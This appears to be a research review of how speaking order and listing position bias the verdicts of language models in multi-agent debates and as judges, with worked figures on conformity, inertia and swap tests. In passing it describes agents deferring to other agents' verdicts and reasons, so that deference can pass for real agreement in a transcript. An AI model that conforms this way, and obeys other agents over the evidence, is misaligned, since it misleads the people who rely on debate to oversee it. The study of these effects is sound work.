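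Speaking order also affects some judges more than others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy depended more than a small Qwen model's on whether the correct side spoke first. Models comparing two finished answers favor the first on average, according to *PRIMEAPE* (2026). A model that reads other solutions as advice before answering may therefore respond to order differently from one that picks a winner.

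### Human readers

Psychologists call an advantage for the first message primacy and an advantage for the last one recency. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes the classic 1959 experiment by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell, which used edited court transcripts from a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer. Participants received one side's case and then the other's, either back to back or a week apart, and gave their verdict either immediately or a week later.

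The second side had the advantage when the two cases were a week apart and the verdict came right after the second. The first side had the advantage when the cases came back to back and the verdict came a week later. Many textbooks, and 1cademy's *Primacy vs. Recency Effect in Persuasion*, give a simpler rule that the first message wins when the two are back to back and the second wins when there is a delay between them.

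The usual explanation for the recency result is that people have partly forgotten the first case by the time they hear the second. A language model has the whole transcript in its context and reads both sides without a break, so forgetting over days can't explain why it favors the side it reads last. Miller and Campbell found little effect of order in the closest human equivalent, where people read both sides in one sitting and decided immediately.

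Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested for this advantage under similar conditions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AI debaters about who had committed a crime in a detective story, and then named the culprit. The sides took turns, so the side that spoke second also spoke last. About 61% of people sided with the first speaker. People chose the correct suspect 63% of the time when the side accusing that suspect spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

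This apparent primacy effect may instead reflect differences in difficulty between the stories. The experiment used only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout. The correct side spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the stories, so a 22-point gap could arise because the correct side spoke second in the harder ones. Liu and colleagues would have needed to run each story in both orders to rule this out.

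### How first and last fit together

Speaking first changes what other agents write, while being listed last changes how a reader weighs existing texts. *When Order Matters* draws this distinction between its own result and that of Zhang and colleagues.

The difference explains why a strong agent can lose influence by speaking last. In a sequential debate, the last speaker's statement is at the end of the transcript when the next round begins, but the speaker may already have adopted someone else's answer, as the strong agent did in the machine-key example. Any advantage of being read last then goes to that answer. In a parallel debate, the same agent would have written down the correct answer before reading anything, and being read last could have helped the correct answer.

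Different formats therefore expose a deliberation to different effects.

| Format | Does an early speaker shape what others write? | Which statement may gain from its place in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, then a vote | No | None |
| Parallel debate | No, because nobody speaks earlier within a round | The one the program lists last |
| Sequential debate | Yes, from the first reply onwards | The most recent one |
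| Two sides take turns before a judge | Yes, and the reply may benefit from it | The closing statement, which also goes unanswered |
| Two sides write at once before a judge | Not within a round | The first or the last, depending on the judge |

In sequential debate, the advantages of speaking first and of being read last offset each other. The strong agent's 21-point advantage from speaking first is therefore a net figure, after subtracting any benefit from being read last. The balance may also change during a debate. In the political debates reported in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first speaker influenced the other agents' attitudes in the early rounds, but this effect had largely disappeared by the concluding remarks.

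An experimenter could separate the two effects by having the agents speak in each possible order and then showing each set of finished statements to fresh readers in several listing orders. This would work best for opening statements, because agents answer each other in later statements, which become hard to follow when shuffled.

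## How far turn order moves moral and political verdicts

Most of the evidence on speaking order so far comes from questions with an answer key or from debates that one side had to win. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, the first version of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's Reddit study (2025), tested speaking order on moral questions that a group had to settle together. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same 1,000 contested quarrels in pairs and as a trio, both in parallel and in turn, with every possible speaking order.

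### Two agents, two orders

In the first round of the parallel debates, GPT cleared the narrator by blaming the other party in 79% of cases when paired with Claude and 85% when paired with Gemini. Claude did so in about 55% of cases and Gemini in about 51%. Gemini blamed the narrator alone in about a third of cases and GPT in only 4%, so the outcome for the narrator depends a good deal on which model's verdict prevails.

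In parallel debate, GPT rarely changed its verdict. GPT and Claude initially disagreed on 339 of the 1,000 cases. Claude later changed its verdict in 282 of those cases and GPT in 31. In the 464 disagreements between GPT and Gemini, GPT changed its verdict in 6 and Gemini in 412.

When the models spoke in turn, GPT became much easier to move.

| Who speaks first, who speaks second | Agreement in round one, in parallel | Agreement in round one, in turn |
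|---|---|---|
| Claude, then GPT | 66% | nearly 90% |
| GPT, then Claude | 66% | about 40% |
| GPT, then Gemini | 54% | about 90% |
| Claude, then Gemini | about half | about 90% |

When GPT spoke second, it gave up its own verdict in roughly seven in ten disagreements with Claude. This estimate assumes that GPT would have disagreed on 34% of cases if it had answered independently, as it did in parallel debate. It disagreed on only about 10% when it spoke second, so it would have dropped its own verdict in about 24 of every 34 disagreements. In parallel debate, after it had already stated a verdict, it gave way in fewer than one in ten. *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, a workshop version of the study, describes GPT as two to three times more resistant to change than the other models, but this is true only after GPT has taken a position.

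Claude's behaviour when it spoke second is harder to explain. If GPT's opening statement had not affected Claude's verdicts, the two should have agreed on about 66% of cases, as they did when answering in parallel. They agreed on about 40%, so Claude seems to have moved away from GPT's verdict more often than towards it. This may be because Claude tends to add to or correct a statement it has just read. The instructions for the two formats also differed slightly, which may have changed either model's verdicts.

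The models' stated reasons changed along with their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five of 48 values. In the parallel debates, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's appeals to personal autonomy and boundaries when they changed their verdicts, while GPT most often adopted an appeal to empathy. When Claude and GPT initially disagreed but later reached agreement, the overlap between their values rose from 0.35 to 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. It barely rose when they never agreed. The pattern was similar when the models spoke in turn. Deference can therefore look like real agreement in a transcript, because the deferring agent adopts the other's reasons as well as its verdict.

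### Three agents, six orders

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran debates among all three models in all six speaking orders. Almost every debate ended in agreement. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% ended in the first round, after both other models repeated Claude's verdict. This held whichever model spoke second.

When GPT spoke first and Claude spoke last, the group blamed the other party in more than 70% of cases. This effect disappeared when GPT still spoke first but Claude spoke second, so speaking first was not enough for GPT to control the outcome.

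One likely reason is that the speaking order determined which verdicts Gemini read before giving its own. When Gemini spoke second, it had seen only GPT's verdict and usually repeated it, so Claude faced two matching verdicts. When Claude spoke second, Gemini often had two conflicting verdicts to choose from, and GPT met real opposition on its next turn. GPT also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

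These figures allow a rough estimate of how far speaking order moved the totals. On its own, Claude blamed the other party in about 55% of cases. If it did the same when it opened the trio, and the others copied it in nine cases out of ten, the group's share would also have been near 55%. Even if the group had blamed the other party in every remaining case, the share could not have passed about 65%. Having GPT open and Claude speak last, instead of having Claude open, therefore raised the share by at least 5 percentage points, and more plausibly by about 15, or 150 of the 1,000 narrators.

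One published transcript shows that the first speaker can fail to persuade the others. A British man refuses to spend his savings on a trip to Disney in Florida, and his girlfriend calls the trip a dealbreaker. Gemini speaks first and blames the girlfriend. Claude speaks second and says that no one is at fault and that the couple want different things. GPT opens its reply with "I agree with Agent 2" and gives the same verdict as Claude. Gemini keeps blaming the girlfriend for a round, then blames both people, and in the fourth round accepts that no one is at fault.

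If GPT had spoken second, it would have read only Gemini's statement that the girlfriend was to blame. GPT tends to favour that kind of verdict anyway, so Claude might well have been the one outnumbered, even though the facts about the couple would have been the same.

### A formula for conformity and inertia

To separate the pull of other agents' verdicts from each model's own habits, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one statistical model to all the debates. For each turn, it gives every possible verdict *v* a score, which is the sum of five terms:

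- θ, the language model's general preference for *v*, whatever the case;
- φ, the tendency of this particular case to attract *v*, whichever model is judging;
- α, inertia, which counts only if the agent gave *v* in the previous round;
- γ-previous, conformity to earlier rounds, multiplied by how often *v* came up in them;
- γ-within, conformity within the round, multiplied by the number of agents who have already given *v* in the current round.

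The probability of *v* is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all five verdicts. The last term of the score captures speaking order, since it is always zero in parallel debate, where nobody has spoken earlier in the round.

The estimates are easiest to read as odds ratios, which are *e* raised to each coefficient. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a verdict double, and a ratio of 1 means they stay the same.

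| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 8.27 | 4.49 | 2.83 |
| Conformity to earlier rounds | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Conformity within the round | 8.68 | 1.05 | 5.21 |

Suppose that GPT, judging alone, would find a narrator at fault in 30% of runs, which is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. If one agent has already given that verdict in the round, the odds rise by a factor of 8.68 to 3.7, a probability of 79%. If two agents have, the odds rise by the same factor again, and the probability is 97%.

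| Chance of a verdict that the agent would give 30% of the time alone | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one agent has given it | 79% | 69% | 31% |
| After two agents have given it | 97% | 92% | 32% |

An agent with a firmer view moves less at first. If GPT alone would give a verdict only 5% of the time, one earlier speaker giving that verdict raises the chance to 31%, and two raise it to 80%. Conflicting statements largely cancel out. If GPT alone would give one verdict 30% of the time and another 60%, and one earlier speaker has given each, the chances become 33% and 66%. The earlier statements nearly eliminate the other verdicts but don't change the ratio between these two.

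The formula also explains why GPT seems to behave differently in sequential and parallel debate. In the second round of a sequential debate, GPT's own earlier verdict multiplies the odds that it will give that verdict again by 8.27, while a contrary verdict that another agent has just given multiplies the odds of that alternative by 8.68, so the two effects nearly cancel. In parallel debate, the contrary verdict comes from an earlier round and multiplies the odds by only 1.29, so GPT's own earlier verdict has a much larger effect.

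The exact numbers depend on what else the formula includes. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added a term for the peculiarities of each debate, GPT's within-round ratio fell to about 6.2, Gemini's to 3.7 and Claude's to 0.8. This would lower GPT's 79% in the example to 73%. The ranking of the models stayed the same, and giving each model its own degree of conformity fitted the data far better than giving all three the same one.

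The formula probably overestimates inertia. An agent may repeat a verdict because it gave that verdict before, or because it reads the case the same way each time. The formula accounts for a model's general habits and for features of the case that affect every model, but not for one model's particular view of one case, so the inertia term includes the effect of that view.

A prompt in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) suggests a way to separate the effect of an earlier answer from the model's judgment of the case itself. The prompt presents a dilemma about scarce hospital beds and tells the model that its previous answer was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. By assigning that number at random, an experimenter could measure how much the supposed earlier answer changes the model's next one.

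*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses equations from the physics of social behaviour to predict that a group abruptly develops a shared bias once conformity passes a critical level. That level depends on the agents' initial bias and on the randomness of the debate. If the prediction is right, replacing one agent with a slightly more compliant one could abruptly change the group's verdicts.

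### Shifts in the totals and flips in single cases

The change in each verdict's share of the total can understate how many individual verdicts changed. If, under a new speaking order, 100 narrators who were previously cleared are condemned and 100 who were previously condemned are cleared, the totals stay the same but 200 verdicts change. A 15-point shift in the totals means that at least 15% of cases changed, and the true figure could be much higher.

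In a comparison that did not involve speaking order, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had each model judge all 1,000 cases alone, three times, and compared these verdicts with the opening verdicts from the parallel debates. Claude blamed the other party in 51% to 53% of cases when judging alone and in 56% when GPT was its partner. Although these totals differed by only a few points, Claude's verdict on an individual case differed between the two settings about 23% of the time.

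Each debate also ran only once in each order, so a changed verdict on a single case may be rerun noise. The totals are better evidence, because chance flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out. In the three solo runs, no model's share of any verdict varied by more than two percentage points. But the solo runs may understate how much the totals vary in debates. GPT blamed the other party in 79% of its opening verdicts against Claude and 85% against Gemini, although it had not yet read anything from its partner in either case. A six-point gap on 1,000 cases is too large to be rerun noise. The instructions gave each agent a number, and GPT's number may have differed between the two sets of debates.

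Six points is therefore a safer margin. The 15-point estimate for the trio exceeds it, but the 5-point minimum does not. The difference between 40% and nearly 90% first-round agreement is far too large to explain this way.

The wording of the task can matter more than the order of speakers. Gemini blamed the other party in about 27% of cases when it judged alone. This rose to 52% when its instructions described a debate, before it had read anything from the other agent. The sequential instructions also specified whether each agent would speak first or second, so reversing the order changed a line of the instructions.

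The kind of flip also matters. In parallel debates with GPT, Claude's most common change was from blaming everyone to blaming only the other party. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat this as a partial shift because the other party stays at fault. In their companion study of single models, van Nuenen and Sachdeva count the same change as a reversal because the narrator goes from blamed to cleared. Narrators who asked whether they were in the wrong would presumably also see it as a reversal.

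In the companion study, trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of rerun noise. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The flips were concentrated in cases where a model's verdict varied between runs, and cases in which no one was at fault were the least stable. If speaking order works in the same way, it will rarely clear an obvious wrongdoer, but it may often decide a case like the trip to Disney.

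### Other instructions and other models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the parallel debates with instructions that made consensus as important as reaching the correct verdict, which the original instructions had prioritized. GPT then changed its verdict about five times as often as before against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini, though still less often than either of them.

More flexibility did not always bring more agreement. The share of debates that ended without a verdict fell from 17% to 7% for GPT and Gemini, but rose from 11.5% to 12.9% for Claude and Gemini. Because the agents answered at the same time, both could concede and swap positions. This can't happen when agents speak in turn, since the second speaker knows whether the first has conceded.

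Another variation instructed the agents to emphasise empathy and understanding. The share of GPT's messages appealing to these values rose from 26% to 49% in its debates with Claude. All these variations used parallel debate, so they show that a designer can adjust how readily agents change their minds, but not how much of the order effect would remain afterwards.

The 2026 revision of the study added DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which behaved quite differently. Its within-round coefficient was −0.698, an odds ratio of about 0.5. If it would give a verdict 30% of the time alone, it would give that verdict only about 18% of the time after another agent had stated it. A group of such agents would resist the first speaker.

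DeepSeek's coefficient may reflect a fixed preference for one verdict more than a tendency to avoid agreement. The model blamed the other party in about 91% of cases, so the coefficient rests on the few cases where it could have shared any other verdict with an earlier speaker.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried two sizes of Llama 3.1, but only in parallel debates, which have no speaking order. None of the models in the debates dates from 2026. *When Order Matters* found a first-speaker advantage in teams that included Gemini 3 Flash, but its questions had correct answers. We still don't know how far speaking order moves the moral verdicts of the newest models. The older models' results range from 8.68 for GPT to 0.5 for DeepSeek, which is a reason not to extrapolate from them.

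### Political debates in which the effect faded

An early advantage does not always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had three Llama 3.2 agents discuss abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. One agent played a Republican, one a Democrat and one an American with no stated affiliation. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and the two partisans had instructions to win over the neutral agent.

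A separate model, Mistral 7B, scored each of the agents' statements from 1 to 7 for how strongly the speaker agreed with a proposition, such as that the United States should adopt strict gun control laws. The agents did not have to reach a verdict.

The researchers tried all six speaking orders. Order had a statistically significant effect on the average scores for abortion (*p* = 0.00017), climate change (*p* = 0.000035) and gun violence (*p* = 0.010), but they report no such effect for illegal immigration. In the opening statements and early rounds, all three agents took more right-leaning positions when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

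The *p*-values show that chance alone would rarely produce differences like these, but they do not show how many points speaking order moved the verdicts on the scale. It is also unclear why the effect faded. Ten rounds of argument may have given every side time to make its case, so that it no longer mattered who had started.

Announcing the closing statement may have contributed too. In a separate test, the researchers announced a final statement in some debates and continued others as if another round would follow. The announcement made the agents' positions shift more, and on most topics it moved the Republican towards the Democrat. If the model has a political leaning of its own and returns to it when asked to sum up, the closing statements would look alike in every speaking order, whatever had happened in the debate.

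In their main experiments, the researchers always had the neutral agent speak first, the Republican second and the Democrat third, so that neither partisan would set the tone. But from its second turn onwards, the neutral agent always spoke directly after the Democrat. This may have contributed to one of the main findings, that neutral agents sided with Democrats. Closing positions were similar across the six orders, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, at least for Llama 3.2.

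Adding rounds does not reliably remove the advantage of speaking early. In *When Order Matters*, agreement among the agents had largely levelled off by the fourth round, and the strong agent still won far more disagreements when it had spoken first. The partisans among the political agents had a reason to keep disagreeing, because their instructions gave them opposing views to defend. Agents without assigned views can adopt the first speaker's verdict in the first round, which leaves them nothing to debate in later rounds.

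The rule for ending the debate then makes the early effect permanent. The Reddit debates that Claude opened usually stopped after each agent had spoken once. The political debates always ran to full length, so an early lead had time to disappear.

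## Position bias when a model compares two arguments or answers

Position bias is a model's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears rather than what it says. It can affect a judge comparing two arguments even when agents wrote them independently, because the judge has to read one first. Neither text responds to the other, unlike a closing statement in a debate, so an experimenter can swap their order.

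### The swap test

Suppose a judge in a swap test reads argument A, that the doctor's lie was permissible, and then argument B, that it was wrong. In a second run, it reads B first. If it chooses the same argument both times, its choice followed the content. If it chooses A in one run and B in the other, it chose either the first argument both times or the second argument both times.

Over many pairs, the test measures how often the judge made the same choice in both orders. For the inconsistent pairs, it also counts how many favoured the option read first and how many the option read second. A lopsided split is evidence of position bias, while an even split suggests that the judge was unsure, because rerun noise also changes some verdicts.

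Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models show position bias when they act as judges. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two responses could change the verdict, according to the history in *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the test on 1,120 pairs of answers and let the judges declare a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs, a small Qwen3 model on 44.4%, and a small Llama 3 model on 76.2%. These rates also include pairs where a judge preferred one answer in one order and declared a tie in the other.

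Rerun noise may account for part of each rate, but not for all of Llama's. A judge that ignored order and picked among the three possible verdicts at random would still give the same verdict twice on at least a third of pairs, so it would be inconsistent on at most about 67%. Llama exceeded that limit, so the order of the answers must have affected its choices.

### Adding an order term

Statisticians often analyse paired comparisons by giving each option a score and predicting the choice from the difference between the scores. Davidson and Beaver extended this model in 1977 to account for the order in which the options are presented, and Cai, Fan and colleagues apply the extended model to language-model judges. It expresses the probability of a choice as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, 1 to 73% and 4 to 98%.

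- If A comes first, the log-odds of choosing A are *d* + *c*.
- If A comes second, the log-odds of choosing A are *d* − *c*.

Here *d* is the difference in quality between A and B, as the judge sees it, and *c* is the judge's position constant, which is positive if the judge favours whatever comes first and negative if it favours whatever comes second. Half the sum of the two log-odds is *d*, and half their difference, the first minus the second, is *c*. With only one order, *d* and *c* can't be separated, because a judge that chooses A may prefer either the argument or its position.

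Take a judge with a constant of −1.14, and three cases in which it considers A slightly, moderately or much better than B.

| Quality difference, *d* | Chance of choosing A without position bias | If A comes first | If A comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 28% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 47% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 99% |

The likelier winner depends on the order whenever the constant is larger in absolute value than the quality difference. This happens in the closest case, but in the clearest case A nearly always wins.

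If this judge's two answers in a swap test were independent, it would be inconsistent on 63% of pairs as close as those in the top row and 6% of pairs as clear as those in the bottom row, even though its constant would not change. An inconsistency rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge, so a low rate on easy comparisons is little evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

### Three judges, three constants

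The constant in this example is a real estimate for GPT-4o-mini. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had three models compare summaries of news articles in both orders, at zero temperature and with ties allowed.

| Judge | Position constant, *c* | Chance of choosing the first of two equally good summaries | Chose the first summary in both orders | Chose the second summary in both orders |
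|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 45% | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 24% | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1% | 1 pair | 794 pairs |

*The constants are twice the published coefficients, which enter the paper's formula with a factor of two. The chances follow from the constants and leave out ties.*

When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose by position, it almost always chose the second summary. A constant this large can outweigh even a clear difference in quality. In the bottom row of the worked example, Haiku's chance of choosing A would fall from 98% without position bias to 33% if A came first.

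DeepSeek was nearly neutral, and the uncertainty range for its estimated position bias included zero. It still chose by position on 106 pairs, because a small constant bias can decide a close comparison and noise can change a verdict in either direction. Those pairs split 68 to 38, which would be unusual if DeepSeek favored neither position, so it may slightly prefer the second.

All three judges tended to favour the second summary, whereas the models in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on average. A designer therefore can't assume which position a new judge will favour.

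Cai, Fan and colleagues show that an experimenter can sometimes estimate the constant without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose the judge reads A before B, then B before C, and then C before A. The three quality differences add up to zero because the comparisons form a loop, so the log-odds that the argument read first wins add up to 3*c*.

This shortcut assumes that the judge gives each argument a stable score. If the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A because of their content, the calculation would wrongly count this cycle as position bias. The swap test avoids this problem because it compares each pair only with the same pair in reverse order.

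### Why close comparisons suffer most

Feng and colleagues tested thirteen judges on an easier and a harder set of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easier set, six models of very different ability each answered every question. In the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they were more alike in quality. Every judge was less consistent on the harder set, where inconsistency roughly tripled. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the best judges, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the comparisons in the harder set.

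The order-term model predicts this result even if a judge's position constant never changes, because the constant is more likely to exceed the quality difference when that difference is small. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), Shi and colleagues also found that the quality gap strongly affects position bias, while a difference in length does not.

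Contested moral arguments are likely to be close in this sense. When thoughtful people disagree about a case, each side usually has a serious reason, and a capable model can state either one well. For example, one side may argue that a doctor spared a dying patient needless distress by withholding information, and the other that the patient had a right to know.

However, the effect of position depends on whether the comparison is close for the judge. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, GPT-4.1 blamed the other party in about four-fifths of quarrels that had divided human commenters. Many of those cases may have been clear-cut for GPT-4.1, in which case a small position constant would have had little effect on them.

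Models also take sides on contested questions more often when they act as judges. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, Reddit quarrels and cultural norms. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and could call a question debatable, but they took a side much more often when they compared short arguments for the two sides, even though they could declare a tie.

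This may be because a judge assesses the arguments as well as the question. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the arguments with one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o became extremely neutral, since it had little to assess. The better-written argument may therefore win even if the judge has no view on the moral question.

Position bias can matter more when a model picks a side, because a slight preference for the first or second position can produce a winner where a direct answer would have been neutral. Radharapu and colleagues alternated which side came first so that neither would always benefit, but they did not measure how many verdicts the order changed.

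Letting a judge declare a tie is also useful because forced choices can't reveal how often it considers two options equal, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove. A judge forced to choose might pick the permissive argument half the time because it sees strong reasons on both sides, or because it sees no difference between the arguments.

### Score options and criteria

A judge can show position bias even when it reads only one argument. Designers often give the judge a rubric that describes each possible score and ask which description fits the argument. Xu and colleagues treat this as a multiple-choice question and test whether the order of the scores affects which one the judge picks.

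The researchers rotated the five scores through ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge that ignored position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, even if it gave almost every text a 4. The results for three of the six models, scoring news summaries, show how much the direction of the bias varied.

| Judge | Chose the first score listed | Chose the last score listed |
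|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Simplifying the rubric does not reliably reduce bias. Most of the models showed the least bias with three or five options and more with two or nine. A judge choosing only between "permissible" and "impermissible" may therefore be more sensitive to their order than one with a few intermediate options.

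Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the scores changed which of four texts scored highest. They compared average scores from ten balanced orders with those from ten readings in one fixed order. The winner differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the type of text. Even for the larger GPT-OSS model, which had almost no overall preference for any position, the winner differed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Order can raise some scores and lower others without producing an average preference.

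Some of these changes may come from breaking ties. Ten readings in a fixed order are nearly identical at zero temperature, so the scores are mostly whole numbers and several texts may tie for the top score. Averaging over different orders gives fractional scores, which break the ties. A change of winner would then show that the texts were close, but not that the fixed order had favoured the wrong one.

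When a judge scored a text on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, in one response, a criterion's position in the list also affected its average score. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and texts, and the largest gap was 0.80 points.

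A moral judge might similarly score the doctor's lie for harm, honesty and respect for the patient's choices. Honesty could receive a different score if it comes first in the list than if it comes last. The judge writes the scores in order, so an earlier score might also influence a later one. The experiment doesn't separate this influence from the effect of position in the list.

### Which of two wrongs is worse?

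The comparisons so far mostly involve writing quality. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which act was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. The researchers grouped the descriptions into six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders.

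They wanted to know whether each model's choices were transitive, meaning that a model that rates cruelty worse than betrayal, and betrayal worse than disrespect, also rates cruelty worse than disrespect. If the choices aren't transitive, no list from worst to least bad can represent them.

There were 30 sets of comparisons, one for each of five models at each of six levels of severity. In 26 of them, swapping the order of the two descriptions in each pair changed the model's ranking or changed where its choices failed to form a ranking. The swap had no effect in three of GPT-5.2's six sets and one of DeepSeek's. It affected every set for Llama 4, Gemini and Grok.

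Random variation between runs can't easily explain these changes, because Wasson and colleagues read the probability that each model assigned to each answer before it wrote one, rather than sampling a few answers.

But 26 out of 30 is compatible with order leaving most individual judgements unchanged. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and reversing the preference in a single pair can change the whole set's result. If exchanging the descriptions reversed only 9% of preferences, independently of one another, about 86% of sets would still contain at least one reversal.

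Some changes were much larger than that. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care ranked worst in the original order and second least bad in the reverse order, although the acts and the question were the same. Most of the other principles also moved.

Averaging over both orders is a common remedy for position bias, but here it could hide the instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all levels of severity and both orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking. Violating physical care ranked as the most serious and violating loyalty as the least. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. Because the averages also combined different levels of severity, order alone may not have caused the mismatch.

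The experiment also casts doubt on estimating a position constant from three comparisons in a circle. In 24 of the 60 combinations of model, severity and order, the choices failed even the loosest test for a single ranking. An analyst who assumed stable moral scores could therefore mistake inconsistent preferences for position bias, or the reverse.

Wasson and colleagues tested models without reasoning, so the models chose before working through the case. Models that reason first might choose more consistently when the order changes.

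### Four parts of a yes-or-no answer

A yes-or-no question also presents two options in an order, and a model may favor one of the two words whatever the question. Suppose a model acting as judge answers "no" when asked whether it approves of a doctor's lie, and "no" again when asked whether it opposes the lie. It may favor the word "no", favor the option printed last, or have some other reason unrelated to the doctor.

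Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates four influences on such an answer:

- *Stance* is the model's view of the case, apart from the form of the question.
- *Position* is the pull of the option printed first or last.
- *Word* is the pull of "yes" or "no", whichever view it expresses.
- *Verdict* is a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes, even when the answer is a neutral label such as A or B.

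The experiment covered ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the models could do. The models answered questions about twenty moral dilemmas, including assisted dying and sacrificing someone for the greater good. The main analysis used eighteen of these, because some models refused to answer the other two. In total, Huang collected 1.35 million responses.

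Huang measured stance without a yes-or-no question by having the models separately rate two courses of action, one that brought the greater overall benefit and one that followed a moral rule. The ratings used 24 combinations of scale and wording. The stance, θ, is the average rating of the beneficial course minus that of the rule-following course, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Huang then asked whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first in half of the questions and "no" first in the other half. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other, so half its answers should be "yes" whichever word is printed first. In a further set of questions, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels and varied which label meant "yes" and which meant "no".

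| Model | "Yes" answers when "yes" came first | "Yes" answers when "yes" came second | Affirmative answers with labels A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 46% | 51% | 71% |

*The percentages follow from Huang's signed scores. An unbiased model would have 50% in every column. Sonnet and Luna had reasoning turned off.*

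Sonnet 4.5 seldom answered "yes", but it did so 21 percentage points more often when "yes" was listed second instead of first. On Huang's scale from −1 to 1, its total yes-no bias with "yes" first was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to position, with a difference of about 33 points. With neutral labels, neither model clearly tended to affirm or reject what the question proposed.

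Luna showed almost no bias in the ordinary yes-or-no test, but when the options were labelled A and B, it affirmed what the question proposed 71% of the time. Other labels produced the same tendency. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled the tendency in the ordinary test, or neutral labels may have triggered it. A model with a low yes-no bias may therefore still give verdicts that depend on how the question is worded.

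Huang summarises how each bias combines with a model's stance in one formula:

*P* = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*)

*P* is the probability that the answer favours the beneficial course, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The framing effect, *m*, is added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. *s* describes how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. When *s* is small, the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other. The formula is the paired-comparison model again, with θ/*s* as the quality difference and *m*/*s* as the constant.

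Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.1. If a model's stance is 0.05, almost neutral, the two versions of the question give probabilities of 82% and 38%. If its stance is 0.6, both probabilities exceed 99%.

A model can therefore have a small average bias because the form of the question hardly affects it, or because few of the dilemmas are close for it. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, is an example of the first case. Seventeen of the eighteen dilemmas were close for it, yet its estimated word effect was only −0.03. For Gemini 3 Flash, only three dilemmas were close, and the formula found a bias toward "no" and an opposing bias toward the option printed first. The same dilemmas can thus test position bias more strictly in one model than in another.

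The direction of the position effect also varied. In the yes-or-no questions, both Gemini models favoured the option printed first, while every Claude model with a sizeable effect favoured the last. The Claude result agrees with Haiku's preference for the second of two summaries. With other labels, however, the same model could favour the opposite position, so the direction depended partly on the labels.

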